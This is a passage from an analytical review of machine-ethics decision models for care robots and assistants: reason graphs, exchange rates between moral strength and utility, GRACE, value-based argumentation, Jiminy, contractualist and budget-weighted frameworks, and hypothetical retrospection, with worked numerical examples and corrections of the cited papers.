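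The 2024 paper contains no experiments. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis from the following year, provides a first implementation in the simulated world with the narrow bridge. It treats the duty not to push anyone off the bridge as a constraint, which a filter on the robot's actions can enforce. It treats rescuing a drowning person as a task, which the robot has to train for as it would for a delivery. In initial tests, the robot learned its duties from corrections and acted on them.

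The judge in these tests was a program with prewritten rules, so the robot was recovering a moral theory its designer already had. The random graphs in Luxembourg have the same limitation. The thesis also discusses the objection that this kind of reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities. That is a serious gap for the care robot, because it is almost always uncertain whether a patient needs resuscitation.

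GRACE, the 2026 system in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extends the approach to language models. Its main example is an imaginary therapy assistant with two rules. It must protect private data and follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second rule ranks higher. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the assistant protects it and does nothing. A moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The assistant then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

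Then a similar message arrives with a request not to intervene. The correction did not rank reporting against the patient's wishes, so both reporting the risk and respecting the request count as permissible. The 2024 design would choose between them at random. GRACE leaves the choice to its decision module, which pursues the assistant's goals and can take into account how likely the patient is to come to harm. This is better than choosing at random, but the decision module isn't built to answer moral questions. With weighted reasons, the seriousness of the danger could count directly.

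GRACE has early implementations for reinforcement learning and for language models, but it has not yet been tested with human overseers. The paper mentions the Luxembourg model as another way to formalise reasons, and the two could work together. A correction contains a fact that should have counted and a verdict about one case. The fact could add a reason to the graph, and the verdict could become another case for learning the weights, so one objection from a nurse would improve both the graph and the weights.

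## Combining moral strength with usefulness in the final choice

However the designers arrive at the moral weights, the robot uses the last argument in the graph to add each option's moral strength to its expected utility and select the option with the highest total. When every fact is known, the robot instead filters the options first and considers utility afterwards. Baum and colleagues gave two reasons for abandoning that order under uncertainty, and Speith repeats both in the dissertation.

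### Small differences and physical forces

Suppose giving medicine has a moral strength of 0.301 and an expected utility of 1, while fetching a nurse has a moral strength of 0.300 and an expected utility of 5. If the robot filters first, it has to use the moral strengths to decide which options are permissible. It then has to give the medicine if only the strongest option is permissible, or if the cutoff is 0.3005. Baum and colleagues find it odd that such a tiny moral difference should rule out a far more useful option. Adding moral strength to expected utility avoids this, because fetching a nurse wins by 5.300 to 1.301.

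The argument works against those two filters, but it only concerns negligible differences. The sum also lets a large advantage in utility outweigh a large moral difference, so the robot left a patient who certainly needed resuscitation, by a score of 12 to 5.667. You can agree that a thousandth of a point shouldn't decide the choice without agreeing that utility should outweigh a large moral difference. Speith grants that another filter might solve the problem but expects it to be complicated and hard to design.

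The other argument compares reasons to physical forces. Moral principles pull the robot towards some options and its job pulls it towards others, and physicists combine forces by adding them. Baum and colleagues compare adding with multiplying, using one option with a moral strength of 18 and a utility of 3, and another with 10 of each. The first option has the higher sum, 21 to 20, but the second has the higher product, 100 to 54. Multiplying penalises imbalance between the two quantities, which Baum and colleagues don't want to do systematically.

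But physicists can add two forces because they measure both in newtons. Moral strength and utility have no common unit, since moral strength is a probability times a relevance, while utility is the number of points the designers choose to award for the robot's work. The scale of those points can therefore change the final choice. If every utility in the example were 15% higher, the balanced option would win, by 21.5 to 21.45.

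The product doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change how the products rank. But adding the same number to every utility can. If the designers add 20 points to each, the products become 18 × 23 = 414 and 10 × 30 = 300, and the unbalanced option wins. Utility theory allows both changes because neither affects which option has the highest expected utility, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect which day was the hottest. So neither rule gives a stable answer until somebody chooses a scale for the utilities. Baum and colleagues say they haven't finally settled on the sum, and mention a weighted combination as an alternative.

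Adding moral strength and utility also rules out some compromises, however the two are scaled. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains geometrically that fixed weights can select only points on the outer edge of what is achievable. Suppose one option has a moral strength of 10 and no utility, another has a utility of 10 and no moral strength, and a third has 4 of each. Whatever the weights, one of the first two options beats the third. A filter that required a moral strength of at least 4 and then maximised utility would select the third. For the care robot, this option might be to call a nurse on the way to the charger, which a hospital could well prefer.

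### The missing exchange rate

At the patient's door, the moral strengths were 0.067 for answering and 0.300 for charging. If the hospital now measures the robot's work only by how promptly it answers requests, answering might have a utility of 0.2 and charging a utility of 0. Adding utility to moral strength gives totals of 0.267 for answering and 0.300 for charging, so the robot charges. If the hospital then multiplies the utilities by ten, the totals become 2.067 and 0.300, and the robot answers, even though the patient, the principles and the job are the same.

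The model therefore needs an exchange rate $\lambda$:

$$\mathit{total}(\phi) = \lambda \cdot \mathit{strength}_{\mathit{overall}}(\mathit{Arg}_{\phi}) + EU(\phi \mid \theta).$$

The exchange rate between moral strength and utility is the number of points of utility the robot should give up for one unit of moral strength. Baum, Hermanns and Speith use plain numbers as weights, which in effect sets this rate to 1, but a rate of 1 means something different on every scale of utility.

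The rate matters a great deal for the patient. With relevances of 2/3 and 1/3, the moral reasons favour answering when the chance of a resuscitation is above 1/3. If charging is more useful by $\Delta$ points, the robot answers only when the chance is above

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{\Delta}{\lambda}.$$

With an advantage of 0.3 and a rate of 1, this gives the earlier figure of 0.633. A rate of 10 lowers it to 0.363. With the utilities of 5 and 12, charging scores 7 points higher than staying, so even when the patient certainly needs resuscitation, the robot will stay only if the rate is above 10.5.

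This weakens an advantage Speith claims for the model, namely that engineers can build the moral and instrumental parts independently. Speith suggests that the utilities could even come from machine learning. But if engineers retrain that component and its scores come out ten times as large, moral strength will have a tenth of its former weight relative to utility, even though nobody has changed the principles. Longer planning can have the same effect. A robot that adds up utility over a whole day will often find larger differences in utility than one that looks an hour ahead, while moral strength still concerns only the current decision.

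The designers could try to remove the units by rescaling the utilities in each decision, so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. At the patient's door, answering would then have a utility of 1 whether its real advantage was 2 points or 0.002, so a trivial convenience would count as much as a serious one. A single scale for all situations avoids this, but if its lowest point is the destruction of the robot, everyday differences may become too small to matter.

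There may be no correct rate for trading moral strength against usefulness. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe morality and self-interest as separate domains with their own standards, and report that philosophers disagree about whether any further standpoint takes both into account. Knoks and Slavkovik also expect that reasons are not just numbers that can always be added up.

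For the care robot, though, the utilities represent the hospital's purposes, and the robot has no interests of its own that could conflict with morality. Hospitals already decide how much staff time to spend on reducing a risk, and they could set the exchange rate in a similar way. Suppose the staff agree that the robot should give up 5 points of utility to avoid a 10% chance of abandoning a dying patient. Avoiding that chance has a moral strength of 0.067, so the rate must be at least 5/0.067 = 75. The staff would also have to check what the utilities already include. Baum and colleagues' example utility function rewards rescues, so a rescue could be counted twice, once as utility and once as moral strength.

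Another approach is to set the rate so high that utility can never outweigh morality. This can work if the system is able to comply fully. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although eating them would have raised its score. Neufeld tried a weighted sum, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had used in 2021 to build ethical rewards into an agent's learning environment. Neufeld also tried a ranked method, which puts the ethical objective first up to a threshold and then considers the score. Both methods produced the same behaviour.

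In that game, a logic program could check whether each move complied with the rules. The care robot can't sort its options this way, because each of them may break a principle. A rate that always lets the morally better option win must then do so even when that option is only negligibly better. If it is morally better by 0.001 and the other option's utility is higher by 2, the rate has to be above 2,000. At that rate, the sum behaves like the filter that Baum and colleagues wanted to replace.

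### A top priority with a price

Designers who choose lexicographic weights want to rule out trading a rescue for anything else. The weights do stop lower-ranked principles from outweighing the rescue, but a modest gain in usefulness still can, because Speith's function $\mathit{force}$ reduces each list of weights to a single number before the robot adds expected utility. At the patient's door, the lists (0.1, 0) for answering and (0, 0.9) for charging become 0.1 and 0, so the robot leaves if charging is more useful by more than 0.1. With the original utilities of 0.2 for answering and 0.5 for charging, the totals are 0.3 and 0.5, and the robot leaves.

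The conversion also removes the difference between the ranks when the robot compares them with usefulness. If the patient certainly needs resuscitation, answering gets 1 and charging gets 0. If the patient certainly wants water, answering gets 0 and charging gets 1, because $\mathit{force}$ is now taken from the second place in the lists. The principle that protects a life and the one that protects a battery can therefore each withstand a utility advantage of up to 1.

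When the chance of a resuscitation is 10%, any advantage above 0.1 overrides the rescue principle. A gain of 0.5 points would therefore be enough for the robot to leave a patient who may be dying, but not enough for it to skip a charge that its battery principle certainly requires. A hospital that chose these weights to put life first would probably not want this.

The simplest repair is to add expected utility to the end of each list. Answering then has (0.1, 0, 0.2) and charging has (0, 0.9, 0.5). Answering wins because its first value is higher, whatever the utilities are.

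### Guarantees before and reasons afterwards

Baum and colleagues concede that adding moral strength and utility together makes strong guarantees about the robot's behaviour more or less impossible. They warn that the robot may not always attempt a rescue when an emergency is improbable, but this understates the problem, since utility can also outweigh an emergency that is certain.

They say that the robot may not be verifiably ethical but its behaviour is always justifiable, because it acts on the best reasons it has and can state them. With verification, the hospital would know in advance what the robot would do in every situation it might meet, whereas a justification covers one decision at a time and usually comes afterwards.

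This offers little reassurance, because every robot that maximises the sum has such a justification, whatever the exchange rate. The robot that leaves a dying patient can truthfully cite its 12 points against 5.667. In the 2024 paper, Baum and colleagues distinguish internal justification, which depends on the reasons an agent has, from external justification, which depends on the reasons there actually are. The graph provides at most an internal justification.

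The sum does allow one guarantee, however. If the designers can ensure that no option is ever more than $B$ points more useful than another, the robot will never choose an option whose moral strength is more than $B/\lambda$ below the highest, because no advantage in utility could make up for a larger gap. With a limit of 7 points and a rate of 75, the largest possible sacrifice of moral strength is 0.093. In a certain emergency where no other principle applies, answering is ahead by 0.667, so the robot will always stay. Engineers could prove this before the robot entered the ward, but would have to prove it again whenever someone changed the utility function.

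Baum has since gone back to separating moral from instrumental reasoning. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, which Baum co-wrote, argues that the two resist integration into one procedure and calls compressing them into a single decision function the flattening problem. According to the paper, this compression hides the grounds of decisions, makes moral constraints fail in new situations, leaves the people affected with nothing specific to contest, and forces engineers to verify the whole system at once. The objection about verification applies to the graph, but those about visibility and contestability largely do not, because the graph keeps the moral and instrumental numbers apart until the last step.

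### Protecting the moral side

People who build learning systems face the same choice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found many systems that add ethics as an extra reward and others that treat it as a constraint, sometimes with a penalty for breaches. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) takes the second approach. Its agent has a mission, such as getting quickly from one place to another, and a formula of deontic logic prohibits certain ways of doing it. The method improves the agent's behaviour step by step within the constraint, but it reaches a local maximum, so a more useful permitted behaviour may exist.

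For the care robot, there are three obvious ways to limit the influence of utility. This table shows what each would do at the patient's door, where the moral strengths are 0.067 for answering and 0.300 for charging:

| Rule | Utilities 0.2 and 0 | Utilities 2 and 0 | Can the robot run out of options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add strength and utility | charge | answer | no |
| Infinite penalty for possibly breaking the rescue principle | answer | answer | only if other principles carry the penalty too |
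| Keep options within 0.05 of the highest strength, then maximise utility | charge | charge | no |
| Maximise strength and use utility to break ties | charge | charge | no |

Speith mentions that $\mathit{force}$ could be changed to include infinite penalties, which would give undesirable options a value of −∞, and says that a robot using them could not guarantee liveness. Suppose the rescue principle and the battery principle both carry this penalty. Each option might break one of the principles, so both options get −∞. The dissertation's pseudocode starts with no option and a best score of −∞, and it accepts an option only if its score is higher than the best so far. It therefore returns nothing, and the robot stops. Under the formula in the final argument, the options would tie and the robot would pick one at random, as if neither penalty existed.

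If only one principle carries the penalty, the robot can't get stuck, because each of Speith's principles has a single set of permitted options, and choosing one of them never breaks the principle. If several principles carry it, the robot still can't get stuck as long as their permitted sets share at least one option, such as calling a nurse. Designers can check this by comparing the sets once. The greater difficulty is that a penalty for any possible breach, like lexicographic weights, lets even the slightest chance of an emergency determine the robot's choice. To avoid that, designers would have to apply the penalty only above some probability, which brings back the arbitrary cutoffs of the threshold principles.

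Baum and colleagues and Speith accept that a robot may have to stop in very dangerous settings. They think that moral constraints should absolutely override usefulness in lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2018 paper adds automated trading. This is reasonable where doing nothing is fairly safe, as when a weapon doesn't fire. But a care robot that freezes at the door abandons the patient, as it would if it left to charge.

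Some systems have a fallback for when no action is permitted. The normative supervisor that Neufeld uses was originally a filter for forbidden actions. If it finds no permitted action, a "lesser evil" module scores the actions by how much of the rule system they violate, and the supervisor recommends only those that violate the least. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) has a similar rule for whole plans, which selects a fully acceptable plan if there is one and otherwise the plan with the lowest probability of a morally objectionable outcome. Both rules let the system act when no option is fully acceptable, but the prohibition is then no longer absolute.

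Using utility only to break ties preserves liveness without a fallback, because a finite set of options always has a morally strongest member. It also makes the scale of utility irrelevant. Ties are more common than they might seem, since any two options permitted by the same principles have the same strength. A robot with many harmless options would often be free to choose the most useful one. At the patient's door, however, different principles permit the two options, and the slightest moral difference decides between them, which is what Baum and colleagues objected to.

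The tolerance band answers their objection more directly. The robot first keeps every option whose strength is close enough to the highest:

$$\{\phi \in \Phi \mid \mathit{strength}_{\mathit{overall}}(\mathit{Arg}_{\phi}) \geq \max_{\phi' \in \Phi} \mathit{strength}_{\mathit{overall}}(\mathit{Arg}_{\phi'}) - \delta\}.$$

The rule then picks the most useful of these options. The strongest option always remains, so liveness is preserved. With a band of 0.05, the robot from the first example can fetch the nurse despite the difference of 0.001, but it can't leave a patient who certainly needs resuscitation, however useful that would be. The designers don't need an exchange rate or a limit on the utilities. The rule is also simple, although Speith expected any adequate filter to be complicated.

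It still has a sharp cutoff. It keeps an option that is 0.049 below the best but excludes one that is 0.051 below, so a tiny difference can again exclude a far more useful option. But that option is already noticeably weaker morally than the best one, which makes excluding it easier to defend.

The width of the band matters more. Suppose the battery is nearly full, so that only the rescue principle can apply. Since that principle has a relevance of 2/3, a band of 0.05 would let the robot ignore a 7.5% chance that the patient needs resuscitation whenever charging was slightly more useful. A band of 0.001 would reduce that limit to 0.15%. At that limit, the robot would miss about one emergency for every 667 requests it ignored. The hospital would have to consider this rate when choosing the width, and choose again if it changed the relevance of the rescue principle.

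## Models in which arguments attack one another

In Baum, Hermanns and Speith's graph, the argument for charging has no effect on the argument for answering. Each supports its own option, and a moral conflict appears only as a difference between two totals. Other researchers have based models of moral decision-making on Dung's theory, in which a successful attack defeats an argument unless another argument defends it. These models mostly don't use totals. But two arguments that attack each other produce two acceptable sets (Dung's preferred or stable extensions), so the models need some other way to choose between them.

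### Rankings of values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, use the values behind the arguments to decide between them. In their example, Hal and Carla both have diabetes. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets some at once. Carla keeps insulin in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter. If he takes it and nobody can afford to replace it, Carla will die.

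Each argument follows a template: in these circumstances, this action would bring about new circumstances, which would achieve a goal and promote a value. A list of sixteen critical questions then produces the attacks, for instance by asking whether the circumstances are as described or whether there are alternatives. Hal's case yields thirteen arguments, and these five do most of the work:

| Argument | Value |
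|---|---|
| Take the insulin, because Hal will die without it | Hal's life |
| Don't take it, because Carla has no money and would die | Carla's life |
| Don't take it, because Carla would have to spend her money | Carla's freedom |
| Take it and pay Carla for it | Carla's life and freedom |
| Take it and let Carla buy more | Carla's life, Hal's freedom |

In this example, people lose freedom when they run out of money. An attack succeeds unless the audience (whoever is judging) ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. Facts outrank every value, so if Carla has money, that fact always defeats the argument that she would die.

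Atkinson and Bench-Capon take the moral point of view to be that of an audience that ranks life above freedom and treats both people equally. Such an audience reaches these verdicts:

| Who has money | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | he can't |
| Only Carla | yes | he can't |
| Only Hal | yes | yes |
| Both | yes | either is acceptable |

When Hal and Carla both have money, the argument for paying and the argument for letting Carla buy more insulin attack each other. Hal's freedom and Carla's freedom rank equally, so both attacks succeed and there are two acceptable sets of arguments. The argument for taking the insulin is in both sets, so taking it is obligatory. The argument for paying is in only one, so Hal may choose whether to pay.

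When neither has money, the verdict depends on which argument attacks the other. The two lives rank equally, but the objection attacks the argument for taking the insulin and nothing attacks the objection, so Hal must leave the insulin and die. If the two arguments attacked each other, there would be two acceptable sets, and Hal could take the insulin or leave it. That would fit better with Atkinson and Bench-Capon's view of legislation, in which they expect a lawmaker to be indifferent about which of the two people survives.

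Hal knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does. For such cases, Atkinson and Bench-Capon require an action to appear in every acceptable set for every situation the agent might be in. If Hal has money, taking the insulin meets this test. He should also pay, because keeping his money would be wrong if Carla had none. If he has no money, neither taking the insulin nor leaving it passes, since under the impartial ranking he should take it in one situation and leave it in the other.

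They then try other rankings. A self-interested Hal, who puts his own life above Carla's but both lives above money, can justify taking the insulin in both situations, and they call this morally excusable. A self-sacrificing Hal, who puts even Carla's money above his own life, can justify leaving it, which goes beyond duty. Only a selfish Hal, who puts his money above Carla's life, could refuse to pay when she might be poor, and they don't count that as permissible.

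These distinctions are useful for judging people, but a care robot has no life of its own to prefer. The method also ignores probability. If Carla is almost certainly rich, Hal would almost certainly die for nothing if he left the insulin, yet the method gives the same verdict as if she were almost certainly poor.

A ranking of values may also be the wrong basis for deciding which attacks succeed. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, point out that whether an attack succeeds often depends on circumstances such as the stage of a procedure or the regulation that applies. Their model switches each attack on or off for each context. They find that one assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ranking for each context, can rarely reproduce the same pattern, and that this becomes rarer as the number of contexts grows.

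On the ward, the arguments for answering and for charging conflict when the robot is alone. If a second robot works at night, neither argument should defeat the other then. But an attack fails only if its target has the higher value, and two values can't each be higher than the other, so the two attacks can't both fail.

### A comparison learned from cases

The Andersons' robot for elderly people gets its comparisons from ethicists instead of an audience, using a principle that the Andersons' program GenEth learned from cases they judged. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how the robot scores each of six actions on seven duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it.

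In the worked case, the robot has reminded a patient to take some medicine and the patient has refused. The battery is full. Four of the actions satisfy at least one duty, and these are their scores on the four duties that differ between them:

| Action | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
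| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The principle has ten clauses. Each clause states, for every duty, how much better one action must be than another, or how much worse it may be. One clause requires an action to be at least 1 point better at preventing harm and allows it to be up to 2 points worse at doing good and up to 4 points worse on readiness and autonomy. Warning the patient meets this clause when compared with charging, because it is 2 points better at preventing harm, equal at doing good, and 1 point worse on each of the other two duties. The argument for warning therefore attacks the argument for charging. It also attacks the argument for looking for a task under the same clause. Another clause lets it attack the argument for notifying the overseer, an action that is worse than warning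 only for autonomy. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the robot warns the patient.

Every attack in this graph succeeds, because the robot draws an arrow only after using the principle to settle the comparison. Liao and colleagues prove that the actions accepted in the graph are exactly those that could come first when the robot sorts its actions by the principle. The graph therefore shows the robot's reasons without changing what the robot does.

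It does exclude one kind of action that the robot should consider. Actions that satisfy no duty normally get no argument, on the assumption that they must be worse. But an action that neither satisfies nor violates any duty would score 0 on every duty, and the principle ranks it above charging, which does some harm.

Two clauses can also favour opposite actions. In a second situation, the battery is low and charging scores 2 for readiness instead of 1. Charging is now 3 points better than looking for a task on readiness and 2 points worse on doing good, which one clause counts as enough to prefer charging. Another clause prefers looking for a task because it does more good and is no more than 3 points worse on readiness. Liao and colleagues write that the attacks stay the same as before, but by their numbers these two actions now attack each other. Warning still defeats both. If charging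 and looking for a task were the robot's only options, there would be two acceptable sets, and the principle would give no reason to prefer either.

The low battery also illustrates a better use of attacks. The robot's sensors report both that the battery is low and that it is fully charged. Normally each report would attack the other. But the inference from "fully charged" to "not low" holds only for a normal battery, and the robot has information that this one is behaving abnormally. The attack on "low" therefore fails, which gives the robot a reason to disregard the "fully charged" report and conclude that the battery is low, without weighing the two reports against each other.

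### Norms from several stakeholders

Values and principles can come from people who disagree. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) gives the example of a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms, and the system builds arguments from them.

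The law's argument is for alerting the police. The parents argue that the police shouldn't be told if the parents have been, and the manufacturer argues that it shouldn't report its customers. Both arguments conflict with the law's. The child argues that the law doesn't apply to medical use, but the observation that the smoking is recreational defeats this argument. Two acceptable sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against.

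To choose between them, Liao and colleagues rank six values from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. They consider two rules for comparing sets of values. Under the "democratic" rule, a set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. A single top value can therefore beat any number of lower ones. The set for calling the police wins under this rule because it contains legality. Under the "elitist" rule, a set is at least as good as another if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other set. The two sets tie under this rule because both contain health, the lowest-ranked value.

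The fixed ranking is hard to defend when the stakeholders disagree about it. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drop it because there may be no agreement on any such order. Their system, named after Pinocchio's cricket, looks for a resolution at four levels and moves to the next only if a dilemma remains:

1. Work out each stakeholder's position separately and check whether the positions conflict.
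2. Put everyone's arguments into one graph.
3. Pool the norms, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. Apply rules about whose norms take precedence in the present context.

The arguments also have a fixed order of priority. Statements of observed fact outrank conclusions about what a situation legally or socially counts as, and those conclusions outrank obligations. Permissions also outrank obligations, because they mark exceptions. A permission to break confidentiality when a client is dangerous therefore defeats the duty of confidentiality, however important that duty is. In the graph of Baum, Hermanns and Speith, a permission instead adds strength to an option.

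The main example is a smart speaker that overhears a danger to society. The user's norms require it to protect privacy and to report the danger, but the argument for privacy attacks the argument for reporting, and not the reverse. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission when there is such a danger. The legal norms require the speaker to obey the law, and require companies that do business in Norway to follow the European data protection regulation. Only the manufacturer's norms contain the rule that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

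These norms give two acceptable sets at the second level. In one, the speaker protects the user's privacy, and in the other it collects data without permission and reports the danger. At the third level, the law and the manufacturer's rule about registration together produce a new argument for following the data protection regulation. This argument attacks the one for collecting data without permission, and so defends the argument for obeying the law. This creates a third acceptable set, in which the speaker obeys the law, follows the regulation and reports the danger.

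So pooling the norms adds a sensible position here but doesn't settle the dispute. A fourth-level rule that put the law first in dangerous situations would leave only the new set. Such rules largely replace the earlier version's ranking of values, but they can vary by context.

Liao and colleagues admit that ties can remain. In a short summary, also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues add that designers can specify final defaults for dilemmas that all four levels leave unresolved. They can do this because Jiminy handles only situations that somebody has identified beforehand. The system reasons with written norms because a machine may need an answer before its stakeholders can discuss the matter, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out.

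### One person's objection at a time

Jiminy combines the views of institutions and groups, whereas *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) compares the objections of individual people. It starts from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is permissible if it is justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon requires each reason for rejecting a principle to concern an effect on one person, to come from that person, and to be a reason that anyone in a similar position could give.

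In their model, every moral argument contains one such reason, tied to one value. The reason's weight is how strongly the action promotes or violates that value for that person. Reasons below a minimum weight are discarded before the comparison. An attack succeeds unless the attacking reason is weaker than its target.

In the example, a household assistant knows that somebody has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is talking to the smoker's partner and has to decide whether to tell. The smoker's privacy is an objection to telling, with a weight of 3. Knowing would help the partner make better-informed choices, so autonomy is a reason to tell, with a weight of 2. Reasons need a weight of at least 2 to count, so both do. The smoker's objection defeats the partner's reason, and the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to telling, the rule behind the privacy objection wouldn't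 apply, and the objection would disappear whatever its weight.

Now suppose that five relatives each have a reason of weight 2 to know. If the model added up reasons, their total of 10 would outweigh the 3 on the other side, and the assistant would tell them. In the contractualist model the number of reasons is irrelevant, so the assistant still says nothing. Under the same approach, the care robot would stay with a patient who certainly needs resuscitation, no matter how many other patients needed water.

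Ignoring how many reasons support each choice is harder to accept when the individual reasons are equally strong. Suppose one patient needs resuscitation in room 1 and two need it in room 3, and the robot can reach only one room. The reason to help each patient has the same weight, so the arguments for the two rooms defeat each other. The model uses Dung's cautious grounded extension, which then contains neither choice. Most people would probably send the robot to room 3, or at least want it to go to one of the rooms.

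Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list other limits. The link between a reason's weight and what somebody could reasonably reject is informal, and people could exaggerate the weight of their own reasons to win. The model also doesn't account for probability. If the objection of a patient who might be dying gets the same weight as that of a patient who is dying, even the slightest chance of an emergency decides the outcome. If the designers reduce the weight in proportion to the chance, they are back to multiplying importance by probability.

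### Weighing facts and tolerating conflict

Another response to a deadlock is to ignore some attacks. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, give each attack a weight and let the user set a budget for the attacks to ignore. With a budget of 0, the result is the same as in Dung's theory.

They introduce the budget with three arguments in a cycle: $a$ attacks $b$ with weight 2, $b$ attacks $c$ with weight 1, and $c$ attacks $a$ with weight 4. Without a budget there is no stable extension, meaning no conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Ignoring attacks changes this:

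| Ignored attacks | Total weight | Stable extension |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ on $c$ | 1 | $\{b, c\}$ |
| $a$ on $b$ | 2 | $\{a, b\}$ |
| $a$ on $b$, and $b$ on $c$ | 3 | $\{b, c\}$ |
| $c$ on $a$ | 4 | $\{a, c\}$ |

In the first row, removing the attack on $c$ leaves $c$ unattacked. Since $c$ defeats $a$, the only attacker of $b$, both $b$ and $c$ are accepted. The paper gives $\{a, b\}$ for the third row, but this can't be right, because $c$ still attacks $a$ and nothing attacks $c$. Ignoring the attack of weight 2 is enough to get $\{a, b\}$.

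With a budget of 1, $\{b, c\}$ is the only stable extension. A budget of 2 or 3 adds $\{a, b\}$, and a budget of 4 adds $\{a, c\}$. Raising the budget can therefore increase the number of answers from none to one, but also from one to several. A user who wanted a decision could pick the set that needs the smallest budget.

In the moral application, Baldi and colleagues assign weights to facts and deliberately avoid weighting ethical principles in advance. For example, a care robot approaches a patient who needs medicine but refuses it. The principle of beneficence supports giving the medicine, and autonomy supports not giving it. The risk to the patient's health has a weight of 7 and the patient's reluctance has a weight of 9. These numbers could come from a separate program for assessing risk.

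An attack is as strong as the weakest fact it relies on. The attacks on autonomy and beneficence both rely on the risk and the refusal, so each has a weight of 7. Under these rules the two attacks are equally strong whatever the numbers are. Without a budget there are two acceptable sets, one for each principle. A budget of 7 adds a third, which includes both principles and so recommends both giving the medicine and withholding it, although no robot can do both.

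The recommendation comes from another comparison, in which withholding the medicine has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7, so Baldi and colleagues find a slight case for respecting the refusal. But the 9 measures the patient's reluctance, while the 7 measures risk. If the staff had rated the reluctance at 6, the robot would have had a slight case for giving the medicine, although the patient would still have refused. A calm refusal would then count for less than an angry one. Although the method assigns weights only to facts, it also in effect weights the principles, because putting risk and reluctance on one scale treats a point of each as equally important.

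Baldi and colleagues want their system to lay out a conflict so that a person can resolve it. A list of acceptable sets and their costs helps that person, but it is less helpful to a robot that is alone at a patient's door and has to resolve the conflict itself.

### Looking back from each outcome

Only one of these models puts probabilities into the attacks themselves. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson into a program. In this procedure, you imagine each way a decision could turn out and ask whether you could still defend the decision given that outcome.

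Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. You should toss the coin, because you can defend that choice even if you lose and get nothing: you had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you can't defend passing up that chance.

The program builds one argument for each possible outcome of each action, which states that the action was acceptable given that outcome and its probability. An argument for action A attacks an argument for action B if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

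1. Did B's outcome break a moral principle that A's outcome did not break?
2. Was B more likely than A to break that principle?

Under a principle about good results, an outcome of action A attacks another action's outcome only if A's outcome was better and A had the higher expected utility, so bad luck alone is not enough for an attack. The program picks an action with no attacked outcomes. If there isn't one, it picks the action whose unattacked outcomes have the highest total probability.

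In the test case, a student asks a university library's computer for help the night before an exam. The library's records show that every other student has borrowed a certain book, but recommending it would use their data. If the computer recommends the book, the student will read it with probability 0.6. The student will pass with probability 0.7 after reading it and 0.3 otherwise, so the chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 with the recommendation and 0.3 without it. If the computer makes the recommendation, there is a 5% chance that the other students will find out that it used their data.

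If only passing matters, the system recommends the book, because the only outcome attacked is the one where it says nothing and the student fails. If discovery is as bad as passing is good, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, and the system still recommends it. If discovery is five times as bad, the expected utility drops to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.3 for saying nothing, so the system says nothing.

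These verdicts match a plain comparison of expected utility, and they always will when utility is the only principle and is measured on a single scale. The action with the highest expected utility can't fail the second question, so no argument attacks any of its outcomes. The arguments change the result only when several principles are involved.

Kolker and colleagues therefore add a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book always breaks this rule, so arguments for saying nothing attack every outcome of recommending it, and recommending scores 0. If the system says nothing, the outcome where the student fails is also open to attack, because the recommendation would have made a pass more likely. The probability of this outcome must be 0.7, since the student passes with probability 0.3, although Kolker and colleagues give it as 0.3 in one place. Saying nothing therefore wins with a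 score of 0.3.

### The request at the patient's door

At the patient's door, the rescue principle requires the robot to answer if the request is for resuscitation, and the battery principle requires it to charge if the request is for water. The probability that the request is for resuscitation is 0.1. Value-based argumentation and hypothetical retrospection handle this case very differently.

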